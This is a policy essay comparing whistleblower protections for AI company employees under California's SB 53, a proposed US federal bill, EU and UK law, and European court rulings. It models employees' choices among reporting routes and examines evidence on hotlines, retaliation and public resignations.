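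Employee reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of these reports. This may give outsiders the first official information on how often AI staff report under SB 53.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and others, would protect more people and apply to much smaller dangers. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

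Under the bill, a security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The employee would not have to show that a theft would hurt anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about espionage at OpenAI seems to fit this definition, but he sent it to the board. The bill protects internal reports to supervisors and to people "working for the employer" who have authority to act, and a court might have to decide whether that includes an outside director.

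The bill defines an AI violation as either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the bill as protecting disclosures of the danger itself, but the text is slightly narrower because it also requires a failure to respond appropriately. If the launch team had added a filter to block the water-supply instructions, the engineer would need reasonable grounds to think the filter was inadequate.

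The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required the harm to be catastrophic.

The lower threshold could matter in ordinary product disputes. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. Concerns like hers would rarely involve the kinds of catastrophe SB 53 lists, but they could involve a substantial and specific danger to children. In that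 case, the federal bill would let her challenge OpenAI's explanation in court if she had reported the danger to someone the bill lists.

That list includes regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress as well as people inside the company, so the bill avoids the gap in *Digital Realty*. The list leaves out journalists and outside experts. Federal employees have more freedom to go to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's own secrecy regulations could not remove protection from an air marshal who had told a reporter that the agency was cancelling missions during a hijacking alert. Grassley's bill would give AI staff a similar danger test but not the same right to go to the press.

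Under the bill, no contract can waive its protections, so a confidentiality agreement would not defeat a claim. But the bill protects only a "lawful act", so an employer could argue that someone who broke trade-secret law to make a report had lost protection, particularly if the reported danger violated no law, because the trade-secret immunity would then not apply.

Employees would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could usually go to federal court if the department had made no final decision after 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The bill requires a reasonable belief, so a sincere fear without sensible grounds would not be enough, although Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says employees would only have to act in good faith.

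### Where the federal bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Twenty-two groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

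In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill did not pass and was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Later that month, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Congress had not yet settled the defence bill. There is no public sign that the final version will include the amendment, or that either chamber had passed the protections separately by early December.

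If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That may help, but the bill has not passed even with sponsors from both parties.

Congress could also weaken California's rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on a House proposal that would replace state safety laws for the most advanced AI, including California's, with federal ones. It is unclear whether the proposal would remove SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are in a separate part of California law. After the November election, Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) described Congress as far less likely than before to override state AI laws.

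### When European staff can go public

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, volunteers and former staff, among others. They qualify, whatever their motive, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of certain EU laws. A breach can be an act that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating its wording.

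Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of that Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Before then, staff had to connect an AI concern to another area the directive covered, such as product safety or privacy. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The engineer might therefore argue that a dangerous release was a breach because the company failed to reduce a risk it knew about. If the company had taken every measure the law required, her claim would be much weaker.

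Under the directive, an employee can report to the company or go straight to a public authority. The directive also sets the conditions for going public that OpenAI summarises in its EU appendix. An employee who has reported to an authority must normally give it three months to act before going public, or six in justified cases. She can skip this wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success.

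Under the directive, a person who meets its conditions is also not liable for revealing secret information, including trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to expose the breach. This protection does not cover a separate crime, such as hacking, that she committed to get the information. If her employer then punishes her, it must prove that it had other justified reasons.

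The engineer might have more protection for publishing her logs than for emailing them to one university specialist, even though the email would probably do the company less damage. The directive covers reports inside the company, reports to authorities and disclosures to the public, and a private email to an unauthorised expert may not count as any of these.

### How the European Court of Human Rights weighs the harm

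Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 16 confidential documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. The documents helped show how the companies used legal practices to reduce their taxes. A Luxembourg court fined Halet €1,000, reasoning that the documents contained too little new information to outweigh the damage to PwC.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by 12 votes to 5 that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. The court uses six criteria:

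- whether the person had another effective way to raise the matter
- how much public interest there was in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- how much damage the disclosure caused
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

The judges concluded that the public interest in the debate on corporate tax outweighed the damage to PwC and its clients. Information about illegal conduct carries the most weight in this test, followed by information about conduct that is legal but reprehensible. Information that merely contributes to an important public debate also counts. The court generally prefers internal reporting, but accepts that an internal channel may be useless if the problem is the employer's normal and legal business.

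This comes closest to judging a disclosure by its consequences. An AI employee who revealed that her company was legally releasing a lethal product would have a serious argument. Her argument would be weaker if she also published the model's architecture without needing to, because that would increase the damage without adding much to the public's understanding of the danger.

She could not know the result in advance, though. Halet lost in Luxembourg and then before a smaller panel of the European court, and the final judgment came about a decade after he contacted the journalist. The court also rules against states, not companies. A dismissed employee would normally have to lose in her national courts first and then argue that those courts had failed to protect her freedom of expression.

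### Exceptionally serious failures in the United Kingdom

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 lets a worker report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. She must reasonably believe that her information tends to show the danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. The conditions are least strict if she tells her employer, somewhat stricter if she tells a designated regulator, and strictest if she tells anyone else.

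Normally, she can go to someone else only if she has already raised the matter, fears retaliation, or has reason to expect a cover-up. Section 43H removes these conditions if the failure is of an "exceptionally serious nature". She must still reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and choose a reasonable recipient. A water-safety specialist who keeps the logs private might be a much more reasonable choice than a newspaper that prints the instructions.

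However, a tribunal later decides whether the failure was exceptionally serious, and the worker's own belief is not enough. She therefore takes the risk of misjudging the danger. Parliament did not define "exceptionally serious" by a number of victims, which makes the test more flexible than SB 53's but harder to predict.

British law may also fail to protect employees who warn of unlikely but enormous dangers. The test is whether someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered", and in *Kraus v Penna* an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. An employee who estimates a 5% chance of disaster might fail this test. She could argue that exposing people to such a risk already endangers them, just as a reckless driver endangers pedestrians even without hitting anyone.

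A clause in a confidentiality agreement is void if it tries to prevent a protected disclosure. But the worker loses protection if making the disclosure is a crime, for example under official secrets law.

### The laws in order

The table runs from the law that depends most on procedure to the one that depends most on harm.

| Law | Who has protection | What they must believe | How serious the harm must be | Whom they may tell | If they broke confidentiality |
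|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank, after *Digital Realty* | People who report to the SEC | Reasonable belief in a possible securities violation | No minimum | The SEC | Agreements cannot block reports to the SEC |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Reasonable cause to suspect a legal violation | No minimum | Agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Company rules cannot block reports, but trade secrets are an exception |
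| EU directive | Staff, contractors, former staff and others | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and shows a breach of covered EU law | No minimum for reports; imminent or manifest danger allows immediate publication | The company and authorities; the public in some cases | No liability if they reasonably thought the disclosure necessary |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Reasonable cause to suspect a danger or a violation of the Act | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; no minimum for violations | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Contracts cannot block these reports |
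| Federal AI bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Reasonable belief | Substantial and specific danger; no minimum for legal violations or security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | Contracts cannot waive protection, but the act must be lawful |
| United Kingdom | Workers | Reasonable belief; for most outside recipients, also that the information is substantially true | Danger to anyone; an exceptionally serious failure widens the choice of recipient | Employer and regulators; others if reasonable | Contract clauses are void, but a criminal disclosure has no protection |
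| *Halet* | People who disclose information from work | Good faith and care to check the information | The court weighs it against the damage | Internal channels first, if effective; otherwise the public | The court weighs the breach against the public interest |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable. SB 53 protects warnings about dangers that break no law, which the EU directive generally does not, but the directive allows people to go public when the danger is urgent enough. Under SB 53 and the federal bill, the size of the harm can decide whether an employee is protected at all, but it never expands the list of people she can report to. Of the entries in the table, only British law and *Halet* give the engineer's email to the specialist a realistic chance of protection because of what was in the logs.

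### Whether protection should require a broken rule

In 2025, a California working group on advanced AI suggested in a draft report that the law might protect warnings about risky conduct that violated company policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments that the Institute for Law & AI published as their personal views. They argued that if the law protected employees only when a company broke its own policy, the company would have a reason to write weak policies. Under such a rule, employees of a developer that made no commitments would have no violations to report.

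They recommended protecting reports according to how serious and likely the danger is, as some existing laws do. Federal railway law protects workers who report a hazardous safety condition in good faith, and Illinois protects all employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. The institute argues in its own guide that an AI whistleblower law should do the same, even when a company has broken no law.

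This is a good argument against making company policy the only trigger. It also applies to part of SB 53, since a developer can avoid some violations by promising less in its framework. The law reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it, by requiring developers to publish a framework that covers a list of subjects and by letting covered employees report a catastrophic danger even if the framework is weak.

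The best argument for protecting staff only when they report a broken rule is that they can often check beforehand whether one was broken. An employee can often find out whether the company had to run a test and whether it did. She will find it much harder to predict whether a judge will agree, two years later, that a danger was substantial. The institute itself notes that people struggle to predict whether protections created by judges will apply to them, and it prefers statutes partly because they are more certain. An employee with a mortgage may reasonably stay silent if her protection depends on winning a dispute between experts.

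Clear rules also protect secrets. As the institute points out, if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help someone copy it.

Still, a legal trigger is not always clear. If a framework promises "adequate" safeguards, experts can disagree about whether they are adequate, just as they can disagree under a danger test. Even with SB 53's figure of 50 victims, an employee has to forecast how many people would be hurt by an attack that has never happened.

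The institute suggests a compromise for companies worried about their secrets. The law could protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, but only if the employee takes them to a designated government office that can handle them securely. She would then need to be certain only of whom to tell. A mistaken warning would do the company little harm, because the office could read the logs, find nothing wrong and keep them secret. This depends on the office having staff who understand the logs and can respond before the launch.

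## What the rules reward and deter

An employee has to choose what to do before she knows how her company or a court will judge her choice. She can only guess whether speaking up would work and how it might harm her. A simple model of those guesses helps explain which behaviour a set of rules encourages, including some that no company would want.

### A model of the employee's choice

The employee can compare the routes open to her with one formula:

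value of a route = (p × H) − (i × d × L)

Here p is the chance that using the route changes the company's decision. H is the weight she gives the harm, measured as the most money she would give up to be certain of preventing it. The second half is her expected personal loss, which is the chance that the company identifies her (i) times the chance that it then punishes her (d) times the pay and equity she would lose (L).

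Suppose the engineer with the water-supply logs would lose $1 million if OpenAI dismissed her. That figure is invented, like all the others in the table, but it is plausible. According to case studies by AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The last three columns of the table give the value of each route for an employee who cares a little, a fair amount or a great deal about the harm.

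| Route | p | i | d | Expected loss | H = $100,000 | H = $1 million | H = $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hotline report | 10% | 50% | 10% | $50,000 | −$40,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Report to an authority | 8% | 30% | 20% | $60,000 | −$52,000 | $20,000 | $260,000 |
| Unauthorised disclosure to an expert | 25% | 60% | 90% | $540,000 | −$515,000 | −$290,000 | $460,000 |
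| Public resignation | 5% | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | −$995,000 | −$950,000 | −$800,000 |

Nobody punishes an employee for resigning, but she is certain to give up the money, so both chances are 100%. The expert gets the highest p because he could quickly confirm that the instructions work, and the launch team would find that confirmation hard to ignore.

With these numbers, an employee who cares little stays silent, one who cares more uses the hotline, and one who cares a great deal emails the expert. The email becomes better than the hotline once H passes about $3.3 million. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen, and the model omits many factors, such as guilt about staying silent. IZA World of Labor, which publishes summaries of economic research, notes that employees hold back from reporting for moral reasons as well as from fear of retaliation.

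She could also try the hotline first and email the expert only if that failed. But if a leak on the same subject followed her report, the company would suspect her. If her chance of being caught rose from 60% to 90%, the email's value in the last column would fall from $460,000 to $190,000. Someone who expects the hotline to fail therefore has a reason to skip it, even though the company wants staff to use it.

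Better leak detection also raises that chance. AIWI's case studies include press reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages and documents, and used it to work out who had access to leaked information. AIWI did not check its cases with the companies.

### When every leak means dismissal

OpenAI's policy sets no fixed penalty for a leak, but suppose its staff expect dismissal for any unauthorised disclosure. The engineer's expected loss is then $540,000 whether her logs contain a working recipe for poison or a list of spelling mistakes. This deters her from emailing the expert, which would otherwise be her best route in the middle column, worth $250,000. It also deters a colleague who wants to leak something trivial.

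A severe penalty that ignores the harm does not stop an employee who cares enough. But H measures how strongly the employee feels, and someone wrongly convinced that a model will kill thousands may feel as strongly as someone who is right. The penalty therefore deters less committed employees, who are not necessarily more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the company instead dismissed only 30% of the people it caught disclosing a serious danger. The engineer would then prefer the email to the hotline once H passed about $870,000. That assumes she trusts the company to agree that the danger was serious. If she thought there was an even chance of that, H would have to pass about $2.1 million, so a promise to consider the harm afterwards would encourage her much less.

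Dismissing staff for every breach also gives her no reason to keep a breach small. Suppose H is $4 million and she expects the company to catch her whatever she does. She can send a short excerpt to one specialist, with a 25% chance of changing the decision, or the full logs to a newspaper, with a 40% chance. At a 90% risk of dismissal, each has an expected cost to her of $900,000, so the excerpt is worth a net $100,000 and the newspaper $700,000. If the company would probably give only a warning for the excerpt, reducing its expected cost to $100,000, the excerpt would be worth $900,000 and she would choose it.

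In reality, she has other reasons to hold back. She presumably doesn't want a newspaper to have instructions for poisoning a reservoir, and the company could sue her for revealing trade secrets. But these reasons are weaker when the information is embarrassing rather than dangerous.

### Unclear rules and common breaches

Unclear rules can deter conversations that the company wants staff to have. Suppose an employee thinks a routine talk with an outside evaluator has a 5% chance of improving a decision, and she values that improvement at $1 million. The talk is then worth $50,000 to her. If she also sees a 10% chance that the company will later call the talk a breach and dismiss her, and dismissal would cost her $1 million, her expected loss is $100,000. She therefore avoids the talk, even if it was permitted. She could ask for clearer permission, but may not bother for a minor technical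 question.

Some evidence suggests that people hold back when they do not understand their protections. A report by the US Government Accountability Office warns that federal whistleblowers may not understand the laws protecting them and may be reluctant to report. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, over 40% did not know about government whistleblower programmes. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it benefits from publicising the problem. Neither source measures how often employees keep quiet when they are allowed to talk. The dismissed OpenAI researchers reported fear among their former colleagues, but that account is second-hand.

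A different problem arises when almost everyone breaks some minor rule, because colleagues can't easily tell whether a company dismissed a critic for the breach or for the criticism. Suppose 20 employees publicly criticise a company where 80% of staff have used an unapproved app or kept a document in the wrong place. A vindictive executive could find a genuine breach by about 16 of them, so proof that a dismissed critic broke a rule would give colleagues very little evidence of why the company dismissed them. If only 5% of staff had broken such rules, the executive could find a breach by only about one of the 20, and the same proof would be much better evidence of ordinary enforcement.

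Companies usually keep discipline private, so colleagues have to guess at the reasons from what they can see. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, for instance, thought OpenAI's stated reasons for the 2026 dismissals were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person.

This suspicion hurts an honest company too. If the engineer believes that her employer punishes 40% of the hotline reporters it identifies, instead of 10%, her expected loss from a hotline report rises to $200,000. In the middle column, the hotline is now worth −$100,000, and reporting to an authority becomes her best choice. If she fears the same treatment for going to an authority, she says nothing. In the last column, she still emails the expert. Suspicion therefore silences moderately worried staff or sends them to an authority, and it doesn't stop the most worried from leaking.

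### Whether internal reports prevent trouble

The hotline is worth using only if reports sometimes change what the company does. The largest study that bears on this is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting professors Stubben and Welch, which AIWI cites on the benefits of internal reporting. They used records from NAVEX, the hotline vendor whose tool Anthropic also uses. They could see the type of each report and how managers had handled it, but could not read what employees had written.

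Stubben and Welch found that firms with more hotline reports later faced fewer fines and lawsuits, after controlling for related variables. This suggests that hotline reports are not mainly a sign of trouble. Their article *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the size of the effect from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. When a firm's use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

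These results could mean that managers fix the problems staff report, but they could also arise because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. In the earlier version, firms with active systems tended to be older and more profitable, and firms with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use their systems actively. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because nobody assigned hotlines to companies at random.

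Most of the reports also concerned different matters from those that worry AI researchers. About 55% were about harassment, discrimination and other personnel issues, 16% business integrity, 12% misuse of company assets and 8% workplace safety. Fewer than 1% were about accounting, the subject for which the law first required these systems. The study provides little evidence of how likely a hotline report about dangerous test results would be to delay a launch.

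A low number of reports appears to be a poor target. In a post for NAVEX Global (2018), Stubben and Welch wrote that compliance officers often described their executives as aiming for zero reports. A company can easily reach zero by not telling staff about the hotline or by making them afraid to use it. This argument is correct, although NAVEX sells hotlines and benefits from it.

### What protection and rewards do

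Laboratory evidence supports the model's assumption that employees respond to personal risk. In an experiment on reporting corporate fraud, *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour. But protection also led to unfounded claims, which gave prosecutors less incentive to investigate and weakened the intended deterrence.

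In the model's terms, protection lowers the expected loss but may also lower p, because a reviewer who receives many weak reports takes each one less seriously. This is a serious concern for AI companies, where an expert may need several days to check one report about an AI model. Instead of protecting fewer people, they could hire more reviewers, or reject weak reports quickly without punishing anyone.

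A channel can also fail because nothing happens after a report. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested internal systems in the laboratory with mild and hesitant punishment for misconduct, which it describes as usual in practice. It warns that a company with such a system may appear to follow the rules even when misconduct is common. Safety concerns that involve no broken rule are a little different, since there may be nobody to punish. But if reports almost never change a launch, the hotline may similarly reassure outsiders without making anyone safer.

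Governments sometimes pay whistleblowers, which offsets part of their expected loss. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College on companies subject to such incentives, including state laws that let a citizen sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The findings indicate that these incentives can help deter fraud. They would be hard to copy for AI safety concerns because there is no recovered money to share when a warning is about a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

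Reporting to an authority may be effective once the authority takes up the case. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes research in which firms paid $30.5 million in penalties when a whistleblower was involved and $8.7 million when one was not. Employees' prison sentences were 42 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without. The researchers warned that in most cases they could not see whether the authorities had used the whistleblower's information. Bigger frauds may also attract more whistleblowers. A heavy fine afterwards is less useful to an engineer who wants to stop next week's launch.

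### What staff at AI companies say about their channels

The invented 10% risk of punishment for a hotline report is only useful if it roughly matches what staff believe. AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many of the insiders the group interviewed did not trust their company's internal system. They suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

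This employee's fear does not fit the table well, because the table covers only dismissal. A bad project or a slow promotion would cost her less than $1 million, but a manager can impose either more easily than a dismissal, and she can hardly prove why it happened. If she puts the chance of such treatment at 50% and its cost at $200,000, her expected loss is $100,000, twice the table's figure for a hotline report. Staff could therefore avoid a hotline even if the company can truthfully say that it has never dismissed anyone for using it.

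AIWI gives no number of interviews or percentages in its appeal, and after talking with insiders it had an "okay" impression of at least one company's system. With researchers at Coventry University, it has since designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they would use. To catch impostors, it includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI has promised a report, but no results are known. It does not plan to compare companies, so an Anthropic employee may not learn much about Anthropic from the results.

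Surveys of similar workers also find fear of speaking up. Satellite Evolution, a trade publication, reports an investigation in which one in six software engineers felt unable to voice concerns or admit mistakes without negative consequences. Of those who had not reported wrongdoing, 44% gave fear of retaliation from colleagues as a reason. A policy that forbids only managers from retaliating would not address this fear. In the Outten & Golden survey, a third of American workers said fear would stop them from reporting misconduct, though the question was hypothetical and they may act differently in a real case.

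The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research that found workplace culture keeps AI engineers from acting on risks they recognise. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

AIWI thinks well-informed insiders may avoid OpenAI's hotline if the company doesn't resolve doubts about the hotline's independence, particularly when their concern involves senior leaders or a catastrophic risk. It bases this on reading the policy rather than on a survey. If AIWI is right, the hotline would work worst for the most important reports.

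### Whether internal reporting is especially dangerous

AIWI's two statistics on internal reporting, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers and over 90% of retaliation cases, are both weaker than they look.

According to the law firm Jackson Lewis's summary of the SEC report behind the first figure, about 60% of award recipients in fiscal year 2021 were current or former insiders, and the 75% applies only to them. That 75% also includes insiders who reported nothing internally but knew that people at the company were already aware of the violation. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect In Internal Reporting* counts 108 recipients that year, so the 75% amounts to roughly 50 people. Cleary Gottlieb puts the share at 80% and notes that it had fallen from earlier years.

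The 75% figure covers only award winners. Employees who report a problem internally and see the company fix it typically don't go to the SEC, so the figure leaves them out, and the share of all insiders who try their company first could be well above 75%. The figure also excludes people who went straight to the SEC and won nothing, which makes the true share harder to estimate.

The second figure comes from Stephen Kohn and colleagues at his law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. According to the firm's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures*, they examined retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts over eight years. In December 2025, AIWI credited a figure of 95% to the SEC, but a month later it credited a figure of "over 90%" to Kohn.

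Judging whether internal reporting is riskier requires knowing how many people report each way. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 900 internally and 100 to an authority, and companies retaliate against 10% of each group. Internal reporters would then account for 90 of the 100 retaliation cases, even though both groups faced the same risk.

The next table shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing number.

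| Share of reporters who go to their company first | Risk compared with other reporters, if they make up 90% of cases | Risk if they make up 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times as high | About 6 times as high |
| 90% | The same | About twice as high |
| 95% | About half as high | The same |

Internal reporting looks several times more dangerous with AIWI's own 75%, but that figure is the share among a few dozen award winners, and a modest change in it reverses the result. The cases are also a selected group, since an employee who accepts a settlement or never finds a lawyer may not appear in them. PCaW, a British whistleblowing charity, warned of a similar problem in *Whistleblowing the inside story*, a study of calls to its advice line. It said that its callers were probably already in difficulty and that the results did not describe British workplaces in general.

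There are still good reasons to think internal reporting can be riskier. A manager who receives a complaint in person knows whom to blame, but may never learn who sent a confidential tip to the government. The law can increase this difference in risk, since after *Digital Realty*, Dodd-Frank protects only people who have gone to the SEC. Former SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee argues in Whistleblower Network News' *Internal whistleblowers make up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases* that this gives whistleblowers a "perverse incentive" to bypass their company. Lee works for Kohn's firm, but her argument doesn't depend on his statistic.

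Staff may respond to such incentives. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports after Congress introduced rewards in 2010 for reporting to the SEC. Some employees may have reported to the SEC instead, but the share would also fall if other complaints became more common.

AI companies could settle the question for their own staff by publishing the results AIWI asks for, broken down by channel. They would need to follow up with the people who made reports for some time after a case closes, since a manager can wait a few months before retaliating.

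### Resignation as a way of speaking

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training new models, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and gambling with people's lives.

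The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Mills calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he did not report a breach. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had joined Anthropic for its work on safety and found that work sincere, according to a Wall Street Journal interview relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

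A hotline is nearly useless for such a concern, because a compliance officer could have told Coxon only that the right people already knew. AIWI advises insiders to ask how likely it is that senior managers are unaware of the problem, and Anthropic's leaders had publicly warned about this one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

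In the first table, resignation is the worst route at every level of concern. For an employee who would lose $1 million and has a 5% chance of changing anything, it becomes better than silence only when H passes $20 million. But Coxon believes that AI could kill everyone, and for someone who values that harm at $100 million, resigning is better than silence if the chance of changing anything is just over 1%. He also said he did not want to take part in the industry's rush, a motive the model leaves out. It could be enough to make a person resign even with no hope of changing the company.

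Coxon's financial loss made his warning more credible. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer gained anything from raising the company's valuation, which answers the common suspicion that talk of dangerous AI is marketing. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too and called for a slowdown that could hurt its value. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though much weaker evidence that he was right.

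The resignation's effect is hard to judge. KJZZ says it attracted lawmakers' attention. Four days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, but the Hugging Face attack had already put both companies under pressure. A resignation over a particular project may be easier to assess. Jack Poulson spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned, and AIWI credits his campaign with helping to end the project.

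AIWI found some change at the company in all six of its named cases, but this does not mean that speaking out usually works, because AIWI chose these and 16 anonymous cases from more than 70, and unsuccessful warnings attract less attention. One of the six, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after raising safety concerns at Tesla and received about £10,000, but he was still out of work.

Coxon could speak freely partly because his warning was general. Confidentiality rules make a vague warning less risky for staff than a detailed one, though outsiders can check only a detailed one. This may be part of why AIWI found that anonymous disclosures to journalists were more specific than those from people who gave their names. In April 2025, for example, anonymous insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its leading models from months to days.

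In his post, Coxon also urged researchers at other labs to consider whether to carry on or use the moment to demand different conditions. If many of them made demands together, they could have far more influence than he had alone, because a company can replace one researcher more easily than a whole team. But if only the most worried researchers leave, their labs lose the people most likely to object at the next launch review.

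## Arguments for and against putting procedure first

People can defend putting procedure first by arguing that staff who decide for themselves when to reveal secrets will, on the whole, cause more harm than they prevent. This argument doesn't require believing that secrets matter more than lives.

### Why a company might ignore the employee's reasons

The engineer with the water-supply logs knows her own tests well, but she may not know that another team added a filter yesterday. Her managers can collect evidence from several teams, which she usually can't do. The company can't tell in advance which worried employees are missing something, so it asks all of them to raise concerns internally. But managers can be missing evidence too. The risk of missing evidence is a good reason to pool it before anyone acts, but a weaker reason to keep the logs from a water-safety specialist, who may know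 something that nobody at the company knows.

A disclosure can also be dangerous in itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Whether or not they were right, nobody could make the design secret again. An AI researcher who publishes a model's architecture to warn about it takes a similar risk, but this argument hardly applies to an employee who reveals only that a team skipped a safety test.

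Transformer says executives are right to fear that their companies could become unmanageable, or that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Such leaks can affect safety as well as profits, because a developer that cannot trust its staff with secrets will probably share them with fewer people, and then fewer people can notice a dangerous result. But companies already cope with some exceptions, since their staff can take certain concerns to the authorities without permission. The argument counts against letting staff reveal whatever they like, but not against every further exception.

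A rule that ignores a leak's content also treats staff alike. If managers judged each leak by its merits, they might forgive one that embarrassed a rival team and punish one that embarrassed their own. Under a purely procedural rule, they don't have to decide whose fears are sensible. But the rule is fair only if the company enforces it evenly, which is hard to check when most staff break it. A harm test wouldn't end favouritism either, because someone still has to decide how serious the danger was.

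### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning people may disclose too much if each can act alone, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. They compare it to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the employee who leaks a secret is likely to be the one who most overestimated the benefit of leaking it, and colleagues who judged better cannot undo the leak by staying silent.

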